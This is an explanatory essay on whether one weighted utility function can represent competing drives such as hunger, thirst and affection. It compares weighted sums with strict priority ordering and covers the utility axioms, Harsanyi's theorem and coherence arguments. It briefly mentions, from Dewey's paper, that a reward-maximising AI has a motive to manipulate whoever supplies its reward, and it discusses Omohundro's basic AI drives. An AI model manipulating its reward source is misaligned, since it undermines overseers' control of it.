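# Whether one weighted utility function can stand in for competing drives, and where strict priority ordering fails to describe human-like motivation

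## Drives, utility functions and priority orderings

People and animals rarely have just one motive at a time. Hunger, thirst, fear, tiredness and affection can all affect what someone does next, but the body can usually do only one thing. Theorists have two main ways of describing how many motives lead to one act. Some give each option a single score that takes all the motives into account. Others rank the motives, so that a lesser one counts only when the more important ones don't settle the choice. The dispute is partly about whether a single score can reproduce every way of combining motives, which is a mathematical question, and partly about which description fits real people and animals.

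In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle mentions a man who is equally hungry and thirsty, stands at the same distance from food and drink, and is bound to stay where he is. Aristotle uses the man only as an analogy in an argument about why the earth rests at the centre of the universe, but choosing between equally strong drives is a real difficulty.

A less evenly balanced case is more useful. A woman returns from a day's hike hungry and thirsty, and finds a message from a friend who has had bad news and wants her company. A bakery, a drinking fountain and the friend's house lie in different directions, and she has time for only one before dark. What determines where she goes?

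### One walk under different rules

A drive is an internal source of motivation whose strength depends on the agent's condition. A person's thirst, for example, may be weak at breakfast, grow strong later and fade once she drinks. Psychologists have tried to plot such changes. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), the American learning theorist Clark Hull described the hunger drive as rising in nearly a straight line over the first three hours without food, levelling off, and climbing again to a peak at about 59 hours. It then declines as starvation weakens the animal, and at around 100 hours it has dropped to the threshold for any action. Affection for a friend fits the definition less well, since a message can raise it as much as any internal shortage can, but it also competes with thirst to direct what the person does.

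Suppose we give each destination an illustrative score from 0 to 10 for how well it would satisfy each drive. The bakery sells a little milk, and the friend can offer tea and a biscuit.

| Destination | Hunger | Thirst | Friendship | Weighted sum (weights 3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 8 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Fountain | 0 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Friend's house | 2 | 3 | 9 | 21 |

A utility function assigns each outcome one real number, with higher numbers for the outcomes she prefers. A weighted sum is a utility function that multiplies each drive's score by a fixed weight and adds the results. With weights of 3 for hunger, 2 for thirst and 1 for friendship, the bakery gets the highest total, 3 × 8 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 28, so she goes there. If the weight on friendship doubles, the friend's house rises to 30 and she goes there instead. The arithmetic doesn't determine the weights, and a weight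 has no meaning until someone fixes the units of the score it multiplies.

Strict priority instead ranks the goals, and a lower goal counts only when all the higher ones are tied. If thirst comes first, she walks to the fountain because its thirst score of 9 beats 3 and 2, however great her friend's need is. If two fountains each scored 9 for thirst and one had a fruit stall beside it, hunger would break the tie. This is also called lexicographic ordering, after the way a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, define it the same way for lists of numbers, with the first differing entry deciding the order. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the corresponding rule for an agent that learns a whole course of behaviour. The agent maximises its first reward, then maximises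 its second among the courses of behaviour that already do best on the first, and so on down the list.

A constraint is a condition that an option must meet to be considered at all. Suppose she rules out any destination that scores below 3 for thirst. This excludes the bakery, and the weighted sum then favours the friend's house over the fountain, 21 to 18. So with the same scores, she goes to the bakery under a weighted sum alone, the fountain under strict priority for thirst, and the friend's house under a weighted sum with a constraint on thirst. Although strict priority and a constraint both protect thirst, a constraint stops mattering once an option has met it, whereas under strict priority a little more water still outweighs any amount of company.

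### The four axioms

The single number has a well-known theorem behind it. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what a person's preferences must be like if she is to count as maximising the expected value of some utility function. They took her preferences to range over lotteries, meaning options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. An unmarked bus that goes to the bakery three times in ten and otherwise to the fountain would be a lottery in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their conditions, which come to this in the woman's case:

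- Completeness: for any two options, she finds at least one of them as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if she finds the bakery at least as good as the friend's house, and the friend's house at least as good as the fountain, she finds the bakery at least as good as the fountain.
- Independence: if she finds the bakery at least as good as the fountain, she still does when each comes with the same chance of ending up at the friend's house instead. What two lotteries have in common makes no difference to how she ranks them.
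- Continuity: any middling outcome is exactly as good to her as some lottery between a better and a worse one.

A person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u fits her preferences, the functions that fit are exactly those of the form a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number.

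Continuity makes the measurement possible. If the fountain has a utility of 0 and the bakery 1, the utility of the friend's house is the chance of the bakery that would make the unmarked bus exactly as attractive as a sure visit to the friend. If that chance is 30 per cent, the friend's house has a utility of 0.3. On a scale where the fountain is 18 and the bakery 28, the same chance gives the friend's house a utility of 21, as in the table.

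Without lotteries, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function over a finite set of options, but only the order of the numbers matters. If someone prefers the bakery to a friend's house and the friend's house to the fountain, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences as well as 1,000, 2 and 1 do. These numbers therefore can't be used to compare risky options. An even chance of the bakery or the fountain has an average utility of 2 in the first set, the same as the friend's house, but 500.5 in the second.

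Each of the axioms can be disputed. If "preference" just means what someone picks, completeness holds almost by definition, since a person must do something. If it means a judgement, a person may have no view on whether comforting a friend is better or worse than a meal. The economist Maurice Allais gave an example in which people's choices violate independence. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a draw in which 33 tickets in 100 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But when the $2,400 that both options pay on those 66 tickets is removed, many of the same people prefer 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. Independence rules out this switch, so no utility function has an expected value that fits both choices, at least when the outcomes are just sums of money. Giving up continuity while keeping the other three axioms allows strict priority, as Melvin Hausner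 proved in 1954.

One source of confusion is that expected utility is itself a weighted sum. It adds up the utilities of possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Someone who accepts the theorem's four axioms is committed to one number per outcome, but not to any particular way that number depends on drives such as hunger, thirst and friendship.

### A function of the drives, or a sum of them

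Her utility could be a function of her hunger, thirst and friendship scores without being a weighted sum of them. People often treat the two as equivalent, but an arbitrary function can represent much more than a weighted sum can.

Suppose a person is both hungry and thirsty and can choose one of three options. Dry bread scores 10 for hunger and 0 for thirst, water scores 0 and 10, and a bowl of soup scores 4 and 4. Many people would choose the soup, but no weighted sum of the two scores ranks it first. With weights a and b, the soup gets 4a + 4b, bread gets 10a, and water gets 10b. Bread and water average 5a + 5b, so at least one of them always scores higher than the soup. A function that scores each option by the drive it satisfies least does rank the soup first, giving it 4 and the others 0.

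Curving the scores before adding them can make the soup win. With square roots, it gets 2 + 2 = 4, against about 3.2 for bread or water. The total is then no longer a weighted sum of the original scores, though many models called weighted sums do curve their scores, including those in which each drive keeps a bodily variable near a set point. Adding curved scores still can't reproduce some patterns. Under the worse-served-drive rule, raising the thirst score from 1 to 2 changes nothing if the hunger score is 1, but makes the option better if the hunger score is 2. In a sum, that rise must add the same amount in both cases, however the scores are curved, because addition doesn't let one drive's score change the effect of another's.

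Hull's theory has interaction of a related kind. He took the strength of the tendency to perform a learned act to be a product: drive, times the intensity of the signal, times the size of the incentive, times a factor for delay, times the strength of the habit. With no drive there is no tendency to act, however ingrained the habit. In a sum the habit would go on pushing by itself. (Logarithms turn a product into a sum, but only where no factor is zero, and zero is the interesting case.)

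Engineers have met the same gap in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from several rewards at once. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) notes that if the agent combines the rewards by fixed weights, the problem can always be rewritten as one with a single reward, so having several adds nothing. One number is therefore enough for drives that combine by fixed weights. But *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) points to preferences that a weighted sum cannot express, such as fairness between several users. Designers use nonlinear functions for these. The combined rewards then no longer add up from one step to the next, but the standard methods for calculating the value of an action assume that they do.

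The weights on drives can also change over time. Millidge, Song and colleagues model an animal that learns separate values for food and water, then weights them by its current needs. This gives a weighted sum at any one moment, but the weights shift over an afternoon as the animal's needs change. A sum with fixed weights can describe the whole afternoon only if the scores being added already reflect the animal's changing hunger and thirst.

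### What it means to emulate a set of drives

Whether one utility function can emulate a set of drives depends on how much it has to reproduce. The weakest requirement is that it produce the same choices. A stronger one is that it rank every option the same way, and the strongest is that the system work the same way internally.

That evening the woman goes to the bakery. A model that ranks the friend's house second and a model that ranks the fountain second both predict this correctly, and their predictions differ only if the bakery is closed. To match her ranking, a model must order every pair of options as she does, including lotteries that no one will ever offer her. Even a model that did this could use numbers that correspond to nothing in her head.

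Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, distinguishes "ultimate" from "proximal" currencies. An ultimate currency is any single ranking that an agent's behaviour is consistent with, while a proximal currency is a set of internal states that carry the values of the options and that the agent uses to choose. An ordinary chess program has a proximal currency, since it assigns a value to each position it examines and picks its move accordingly. The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* apparently does not. It eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other slugs' eggs, but it leaves its own eggs alone while laying them. This is because laying releases a hormone that inhibits the movement of its mouth, not because the slug compares the eggs with other options. An observer could still describe its behaviour with either a utility function in which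 the eggs outweigh a meal or a strict priority of offspring over food.

Some scientists do argue from orderly behaviour to an inner scale. Spurrett discusses Shizgal and Conover, whose rats chose between tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain, and valued a combination of the two at roughly the sum of its parts. Shizgal and Conover inferred that the rat represents both on a single dimension. Another argument is that many demands compete for control of one body, so a unified measure of value probably helps divide control among them. Spurrett reports that both arguments are contested, and the sea slug is a fair reason for caution about the first.

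Most disputes over whether people "have" a utility function depend on what kind of emulation the speaker has in mind. The online essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* grants that an extremely complex function could in principle model a person's preferences, but objects that other models may be more useful and less misleading. *Utility Functions*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, says that human drives are not coherent enough for utility functions to work well in practice. Showing that a function can fit a person's choices answers neither objection. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* attributes much of the trouble to people reading more specific meanings into the term, such as what a person ultimately cares about. Three claims need separate evidence: that some utility function fits a person's behaviour, that a weighted sum of the person's drives fits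 it, and that the person's mind computes that sum.

### Who has asked the question

Psychologists came to the problem of competing drives through the study of learning and need, and they mostly wanted to explain the mechanism. Hull proposed that when an animal has tendencies towards several incompatible acts, all strong enough to produce action, only the strongest at that moment does so. The losing tendencies contribute nothing, so the rule is not a weighted sum across drives, and the winner changes with the animal's condition, so it is not a strict priority ordering either. Hull also held that the strength of each tendency fluctuates from moment to moment, out of step with the others, so Aristotle's man, equally hungry and thirsty, would not stay stuck between food and drink for long.

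Designers of artificial agents can choose how an agent combines its drives. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, contrast an agent that maximises one explicit goal with a more human-like one that pursues a mix of goals, implicit in the relative strengths of its rewards. They also describe Richard Loosemore's proposal to give motivational force to very many concepts, so that a change in the agent's understanding of any one of them could not change its behaviour much. Writers on agent foundations, the theory of what a goal-directed reasoner must be like, start from the axioms instead. Abram Demski summarises the von Neumann–Morgenstern result as the claim that rational decision making is best-average-case decision making. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their own goals as utility functions.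 He used "drives" to mean tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system would show unless its designers counteracted them, rather than motives such as hunger or thirst.

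## The claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function

Matching an agent's choices is the weakest kind of emulation, and some utility function can always do it, however the agent's drives combine. A draft of Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011), a paper on designing extremely intelligent machines, gives a short proof of this.

Dewey compared several agent designs. A reward maximiser tries to collect as much as it can of a reward that arrives from outside, which gives it a motive to manipulate whoever hands the reward out. An O-maximiser (the O stands for observation) uses its own utility function to score whole histories of what it might do and observe, and takes the action with the highest expected score. Dewey had argued that reward maximisers share a characteristic way of misbehaving, but he concluded that O-maximisers share no characteristic behaviour, because every agent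 can be rewritten as an O-maximiser.

### How the construction works

1. Take any agent and write down its policy, the rule that gives its next action after every possible history. If h is everything the agent has done and observed so far, its next action is A(h).
2. Define a utility function U over complete histories. U is 1 if every action in the history is the one that A prescribes at that point, and 0 if even one action differs.
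3. Build a second agent that maximises the expected value of U. At its first step, copying A keeps a utility of 1 within reach, while any other action fixes the utility at 0 for good. The same holds at every later step.
4. By copying A throughout, the second agent is certain of a utility of 1, and no history has a higher one. It therefore does exactly what the first agent does.

Suppose the policy of the woman returning from her hike is to go to the bakery if it is open and to her friend's house if it isn't. U, which is defined without reference to bread or thirst, gives 1 to the histories in which she follows this policy and 0 to all others.

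Someone who maximises expected utility ordinarily needs beliefs. To decide whether to board the unmarked bus, the woman has to judge how likely it is to end up at the bakery. Her copy doesn't have to judge this, because following the policy gets a utility of 1 wherever the bus goes. U also assigns 0 to every departure from the policy, so visiting the friend while the bakery is open scores the same as lying down in the road. The construction therefore matches her choices but gets her ranking of the options wrong, since she would much rather see her friend than lie in the road.

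The proof also assumes that the history determines what the agent does next. If she tossed a coin between bread and water, a utility function could at best give both the same score. Equal scores are consistent with an even split, but also with choosing bread every time. Hull's fluctuating tendencies would raise this problem if the fluctuations were random. If the fluctuations had causes inside the animal, a utility function could track them by taking those causes as inputs.

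### Tyler's universal claim

By 25 April 2011, Curt Welch and Tim Tyler were arguing about the draft in an online discussion group (Welch and Tyler, 2011). Welch complained that it was all about reinforcement learning machines but never mentioned reinforcement learning. Tyler, who had offered much the same proof himself, valued the draft as an answer to people who deny that humans have utility functions.

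Tyler claimed that every computable agent has a utility function. An agent is computable if a program could calculate its behaviour from its internal state and sensory inputs. He added that, as far as anyone can tell, the whole universe is computable, so the claim covers people. His function takes the agent's state and sensory inputs and ranks its possible movements, putting the one it will actually make at the top. He applied this to robot vacuum cleaners and thermostats, and thought a thermostat's function would be fairly simple because its metal strip bends in proportion to the temperature.

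A critic asked Tyler what the thermostat's utility function was, and he ended the discussion without giving one. If the strip bends by c degrees for each degree of temperature T, one such function is −(d − cT)², which is highest when the bend d equals cT, the strip's actual bend. But to write down that function, one must already know that the strip bends by cT, which is enough to predict what the thermostat will do.

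### An agent that chooses in a circle

Another participant in the forum debate proposed a test case. In each round, an agent faces one of the three possible pairs of options A, B and C, each pair being equally likely regardless of earlier rounds. The agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its behaviour is precisely defined and deterministic, and a few lines of code could implement it.

No utility function defined only on the three options can produce a pattern of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The first choice requires U(A) > U(B), the second U(B) > U(C) and the third U(C) > U(A). Together these imply U(A) > U(A), which is impossible. Giving all three options the same utility avoids the contradiction, but then the opposite choices would fit equally well.

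If the utility may also depend on which pair is on offer, the difficulty disappears:

| Pair on offer | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | – |
| B and C | – | 1 | 0 |
| C and A | 0 | – | 1 |

An agent that maximises this function makes all three choices. Tyler answered a similar case by letting the utility depend on the agent's state. A machine with a three-state memory might move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. His function gives 1 to B when the machine is in A, 1 to C when it is in B, and 1 to A when it is in C.

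He thought it absurd to forbid this. Someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may want a jam one next, and fixed scores for the two sandwiches can't express that. He is right about drives, because eating weakens hunger and so lowers the utility of another meal. The woman might circle from the bakery to the fountain to her friend, and back to the bakery the next morning, without being incoherent.

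Letting the utility depend on the menu is much harder to defend. Suppose that with her hunger, thirst and concern for her friend all held constant, she would pick the bakery over the fountain, the fountain over the friend's house, and the friend's house over the bakery. Her condition is the same in all three cases, so it can't explain the reversal. Only the menu differs, and a function of the menu simply lists what she picked. (Such cycles needn't come from confusion. Priority rules that let an agent give up a little of a higher goal can produce them too.)

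Circular choices can also cost money. If she holds a voucher for the friend's house, she will pay a penny to swap it for one for the fountain, another penny to swap that for one for the bakery, and a third to get the original back. The person who proposed the test case pointed out that a utility function fitted to her choices must rate this loss as a success. A function fitted this way has to assign high utility to the results of any mistake the agent makes.

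### Where the original agent went

The critics mainly objected that the construction doesn't replace the agent with anything. Tyler said that once the maximiser exists, the original agent could be discarded. His opponent answered that the maximiser has to run the original agent to find out what it would do. It then labels that action with a 1 and performs it, and the labelling makes no difference. Tyler replied that without the labelling there would be no utility maximiser, and so no proof that a utility maximiser can copy any agent.

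Both were right, about different things. The proof is valid, and its conclusion is that a fitting function exists. The critics wanted a function that told them something about the agent, and they called this one the Texas Sharpshooter utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. By the same method, one of them said, a rock gets a utility of 1 for lying where it is and 0 for leaping into the air. (Another of their objections fails. It was that a function with only the values 0 and 1 can't satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which need a continuous range. The range they need is that of expected utilities, and a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of the favoured history has an expected utility of 0.3.)

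Ten destinations make 45 pairs, and if the woman picks one from each pair there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of choice. A utility function of the destinations alone, without ties, fits only the 3,628,800 patterns that put all ten in a single order, or roughly one in ten million. Finding that someone's choices follow such an order therefore tells us something about them, and as few as nine choices can be enough to predict the other 36. A function that also depends on the menu fits all 35 trillion patterns, so fitting one to some of her choices doesn't help to predict the rest.

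Tyler answered the charge of triviality by saying that Pythagoras's theorem is also a tautology, and people find it useful. He also argued that splitting an agent into a utility function and a set of beliefs separates what is fixed in it from what the environment can change, and that people care about each other's motives because motives help predict behaviour. The reply to this last point seems decisive to me, as far as it goes. Motives help because a person can do so many things, and knowing what she wants rules most of them out. A thermostat can do very little, so attributing a motive to it rules out nothing that its mechanism hasn't already ruled out.

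One participant who defended the construction suggested improving on it by preferring simpler functions to more complicated ones. People mostly act for purposes that others can understand, so the simplest function that fits a person shouldn't look like a list of everything she did. On this view, the sharpshooter function proves only that some function always fits, and how short and predictive the best one is remains an empirical question.

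### Whole histories and momentary states

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used a similar construction to examine what the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rules out. He was responding to the argument that a sufficiently intelligent machine must pursue goals because it must look like a maximiser of expected utility. His function, U(h, a), gives 1 at each step if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. It has a small advantage over Dewey's function, which scores the whole history at once and so stays at 0 if something forces the agent off its policy, whatever the agent does next. Shah's function scores each step separately, so it still rewards the agent for returning to the policy.

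Shah explains that any policy can be described as maximising something because most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, and an observer who watches one history unfold in a deterministic world sees no lotteries. The only remaining requirement is that preferences be transitive, and the observer can meet it by ranking the history that happened above those that didn't. The theorem does constrain someone who already has probabilistic beliefs and a consistent ranking of outcomes, but very little if an "outcome" is an entire history of the universe.

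It constrains her more if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one time. But as Shah says, a utility function over snapshots can't capture everything people care about, and the theorem doesn't require an agent to have one. A walker who wants to climb a hill on foot won't be satisfied with a cable car to the same summit. The woman may feel she owes her friend a visit because of a promise she made last week. A snapshot that included her memories would capture some of this, but only because her memories record part of the history.

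Hunger and thirst are easier than promises to describe in terms of the present alone, because what the body needs now depends largely on its current state. A theorist could therefore make utility depend only on that state and leave out past events. This claim would have the merit that behaviour could refute it.

Shah's own examples show how little the unrestricted version implies. A robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with the letter A each maximise the expected value of some utility function. There is no particular way to exploit either, yet neither seems to want anything. Shah does expect an agent that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple to be written down inside an agent. But behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether an agent contains such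 a function.

### Pressure towards coherence

An agent whose behaviour an observer can rationalise may still be in conflict with itself. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The two cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their argument eventually and drive off.

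Aristotle's man, hungry and thirsty but stuck between food and drink, is in the same position as the second couple. A utility function that assigns 1 to standing still fits him as well as it fits someone who has eaten, drunk and stopped to admire the view, although only Aristotle's man has a reason to change.

Grace describes three ways incoherence might produce change. The agent may notice the conflict and revise its preferences, its designers or a selection process may favour more coherent versions, or coherent competitors may do better. Her example of the first is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 a week for less than it first got for $5. If the program has a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money,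 and weighs them inconsistently from one choice to the next, then its preference for saving money gives it a reason to reform, even though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence.

She also expects reform to produce ordinary preferences. An agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop a taste for the exact series of trades it happened to make. The sharpshooter function is always available, but a real agent is unlikely to end up with it. Her argument therefore adds to the dispute the point that pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more probable, even though it makes none impossible.

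Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that people are still incoherent in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years, that some incoherence may have benefited social animals, and that the argument may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that cases like the penny-by-penny trades prove their conclusions only by relying on substantive assumptions, which may be false, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs no such assumptions. It considers the assumption used to argue against incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, to be probably false.

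The pressure also need not favour a fixed utility function. London and Mohseni (2025) observe that the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility depend on the assumption that values are stable. In their bargaining models, agents who refine their preferences do better than naive maximisers, both individually and as a group. A person whose hunger and affection conflict might therefore gain more by working out what she cares about than by fixing a rate of exchange between them.

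### Three hikers and one kind of function

Suppose three hikers each follow one of the three rules applied to the earlier table. The first uses the weighted sum and goes to the bakery, the second gives thirst strict priority and goes to the fountain, and the third uses the weighted sum with a minimum thirst score of 3 and goes to the friend's house. The construction gives each hiker a utility function that assigns 1 to the place she went and 0 to the other two.

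On the second evening, the bakery stocks more milk, which raises its thirst score from 2 to 3. The first hiker still goes to the bakery and the second to the fountain. The third switches to the bakery, which now meets her constraint and has a total of 30 against the friend's 21. Anyone who knows the three rules can predict these choices. The ones and zeros from the first evening don't help, and an observer would already have to know where each hiker will go to fill in the correct values for the second.

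If a utility function may depend on a person's whole history, one always fits what the person does, at least where that history settles the choice. It is therefore a mistake to say that human drives are too contradictory for any utility function to fit. But one fits the hiker with a strict priority just as well as the hiker with a weighted sum, so its existence is no evidence for either rule, or for the idea that anyone computes utilities. To make a claim about drives that could turn out false, a theorist has to say beforehand what utility may depend on. If it may depend only on the destination and the present levels of hunger, thirst and concern for a friend, then a woman who chose destination A over B, B over C, and C over A while those levels stayed the same would refute the claim.

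## How a weighted sum represents a set of drives

A weighted sum with fixed weights is a falsifiable claim about drives, because the weights that fit someone's behavior on Monday must also predict what she does on Tuesday. Its defenders also argue that it covers more cases than it seems to.

### What a larger sum contains

Suppose an agent with n drives ranks each option x by the total

U(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x),

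where sᵢ(x) is how well x satisfies drive i, and wᵢ is the weight on that drive. The containment argument is that this agent can emulate any agent of the same sort that has only some of its drives. Setting the surplus weights to zero leaves exactly the smaller agent's total. If the woman walking home puts a weight of 0 on friendship, for example, she ranks the bakery, the fountain and the friend's house at 28, 18 and 12, just as someone with only hunger and thirst would. Since the totals match for every option, the expected totals match for every lottery, so the emulation covers the whole ranking as well as the choice at the top of it.

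A constraint can enter the sum as a penalty. Let v(x) be 1 if option x breaks the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and subtract P × v(x) from the total. If P is large enough, every option that breaks the constraint ranks below every option that meets it. With the woman's original weights and a minimum thirst score of 3, a penalty of 20 lowers the bakery's total from 28 to 8, and she goes to the friend's house, as she did under the constraint. The two rules give different results when every option breaks the constraint. If she could reach only the bakery and a sweet shop with nothing to drink, the constraint would leave her with no options, while the penalised sum would still rank one above the other.

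The argument rests on three assumptions:

- Both agents use the same drive scores. If one scores hunger by calories and the other by how full the stomach feels, no setting of the other weights turns the first agent into the second.
- Both agents add. No choice of weights produces an agent that scores an option by its worse-served drive, or one that acts on its strongest tendency alone, as Hull's animals do.
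- The penalty is large enough to outweigh anything the other drives can contribute.

The second assumption limits the argument most. The argument shows that large weighted sums include small ones, which nobody disputes, but gives no reason to think that drives add.

The penalty also fits poorly with the first assumption. It uses a new score, v(x), which drops from 1 to 0 when the thirst score reaches 3, and no multiple of the thirst score does that. Writing constraints into a weighted sum therefore requires inventing extra scores, and with enough of them a weighted sum can represent anything.

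### Weights on combinations

In *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*, Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009) worked out which utility functions a weighted sum can represent when each goal is either met or not. They attach weights to statements, and an option's utility is the sum of the weights of the statements it makes true. If each statement can mention only one goal, such as "she has eaten" or "she has not drunk", the sums can represent exactly those utility functions in which one goal's contribution never depends on another's. If statements can join goals with "and", the sums can represent every utility function on those goals.

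One of their examples has diminishing returns: satisfying just one of three goals is worth 2, while satisfying two or all three is worth 3. Separate weights on the three goals can't produce this, because two goals worth 2 each would add up to 4. Uckelman and colleagues' method for finding the weights puts 2 on each goal and −1 on each pair of goals. Two goals then come to 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and all three come to 6 − 3 = 3.

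A weighted sum can represent any set of yes-or-no drives if the theorist may weight every combination of them separately, but this can take a very large number of weights. Ten separate goals need ten weights and a constant, while a sum that can express any function of ten goals needs 1,024 weights, one for each possible outcome. Like the sharpshooter function, a sum of this size fits whatever the agent does and predicts nothing about her behavior in combinations where nobody has observed her. The claim that a weighted sum represents her drives becomes informative when the theorist allows weights for only a few combinations, or none.

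### Harsanyi's theorem inside one agent

The best-known argument for adding up the parts of a whole comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he proposed that an observer judging what is good for a society should add up what is good for each person in it. The same mathematics applies to drives, as long as each drive's score ranks lotteries as well as sure outcomes.

For a single agent, his premises are these:

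1. Each drive's ranking of lotteries meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that some utility function uᵢ represents it.
2. The agent's overall ranking of lotteries meets them too, with a utility function u.
3. If two lotteries are equally good by every drive's ranking, the agent is indifferent between them. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

Mongin (1994) states the conclusion as u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b for some fixed weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b.

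By the third premise, two lotteries that give every drive the same expected score must have the same overall expected utility, so overall expected utility depends only on those scores. Suppose a fair coin decides between two lotteries. Each drive's expected score for the coin toss is the average of its expected scores for the two lotteries, and by the second premise, the overall expected utility is also the average of the two lotteries' overall expected utilities. A function that always turns averages into averages can't curve, so it must be a weighted sum of the drives' expected scores plus a constant.

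The earlier case of bread, water and soup shows how much this asks. Dry bread scored 10 for hunger and 0 for thirst, water 0 and 10, and soup 4 and 4. Suppose these numbers are the utilities in the first premise. A coin toss between bread and water has an expected score of 5 for each drive. Someone who prefers soup to bread and also to water must, by independence, prefer soup to the coin toss. But the toss beats the soup by 5 to 4 on hunger and by 5 to 4 on thirst, so she is going against both of her drives at once. (Harsanyi's three premises do permit this, because they permit negative weights. An agent with a weight of −1 on each drive would rank soup first for being so bad at relieving either. A further condition, that the agent never goes against all the drives together, rules this out.)

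*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* makes the same point about a machine built to act for humanity. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have such a machine do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If a designer adds a separate term for equality to the machine's utility function, the machine may make a choice that everybody rejects.

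Yet plenty of people would choose the soup, and they don't seem confused. The problem is in the scores. As *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* also points out, twice as much von Neumann–Morgenstern utility doesn't mean twice as much good in the everyday sense. A meal's utility for hunger has to reflect which gambles are better for hunger. If a sure small meal is better for hunger than an even chance of a large one or nothing, utility rises more slowly than the amount of food, and the square roots used earlier might be about right. Soup then scores 2 on each drive, while the coin toss averages about 1.6 on each, so the soup wins on hunger, on thirst and in the sum. Harsanyi's theorem requires the agent to add the drives' utilities, but it leaves open how each utility depends on food or water.

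The weights also put the drives' scores on a common scale. If the woman's hunger scores ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, her weight on hunger would have to fall from 3 to 0.3 to leave her choices unchanged. Once the units are set, the weights determine how much gain on one drive makes up for a loss on another. With weights of 3 on hunger and 2 on thirst, a gain of two points on hunger makes up for a loss of three points on thirst.

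Neither drive's own ranking contains that rate, since the hunger ranking doesn't cover how much thirst matters. The rate comes from the agent's overall preferences, which the second premise assumes she already has. This makes the theorem much less useful than it may appear for someone torn between a meal and a friend. An observer can describe her overall ranking with weights if it is consistent and respects her drives, but the theorem doesn't help her choose the weights while she is still trying to arrive at that ranking.

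More than one set of weights can also fit the same choices. In a town that sold only soups, bigger bowls might raise the hunger and thirst scores by the same amount every time. Weights of 3 and 2 would then fit her choices as well as weights of 1 and 4. To measure how much each drive counts, an observer needs options that satisfy one drive without the other.

Some psychologists doubt that people have the overall ranking that the second premise requires. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, suggest that there is no universal common currency of value behind everyday choices. The economists Danan, Gajdos and Tallon relax the premise in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, allowing both the parts and the whole to leave some pairs of options unranked. They represent each set of preferences by several utility functions, and one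 option ranks above another only if all the functions agree. The whole's preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) adds a requirement under a different version of the Pareto condition. For any selection of one utility function from each part's set, the whole must have a utility function that is essentially a weighted sum of those selected. An agent who can't decide how much company a meal is worth can therefore still be represented by a range of weighted sums, and she ranks two options only where all the sums agree on their order.

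### A meal, a drink and a second meal

Fixed weights on plain amounts of food and water do not account for satiation, the fact that eating makes a person less hungry. Suppose someone is 6 units short of food and 4 units short of water. A meal reduces the food deficit by 3 units, and a drink reduces the water deficit by the same amount.

With equal weights on the units removed, a meal and a drink are each worth 3. These values stay the same however many meals she has eaten, so neither act ever scores higher. Unequal weights are worse. If food counts double, a meal is worth 6 and a drink 3, so she keeps eating long after she is full while her thirst goes unrelieved.

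Now suppose that she minimises the sum of the squared deficits, which starts at 36 + 16 = 52. A meal would bring it down to 9 + 16 = 25, a gain of 27. A drink would bring it down to 36 + 1 = 37, a gain of 15. She eats. If she always takes the act with the larger gain, and stops when neither act would help, the rest goes as follows:

| Food deficit | Water deficit | Gain from eating | Gain from drinking | What she does |
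|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 27 | 15 | Eats |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 15 | Drinks |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | −3 | Eats |
| 0 | 1 | −9 | −3 | Stops |

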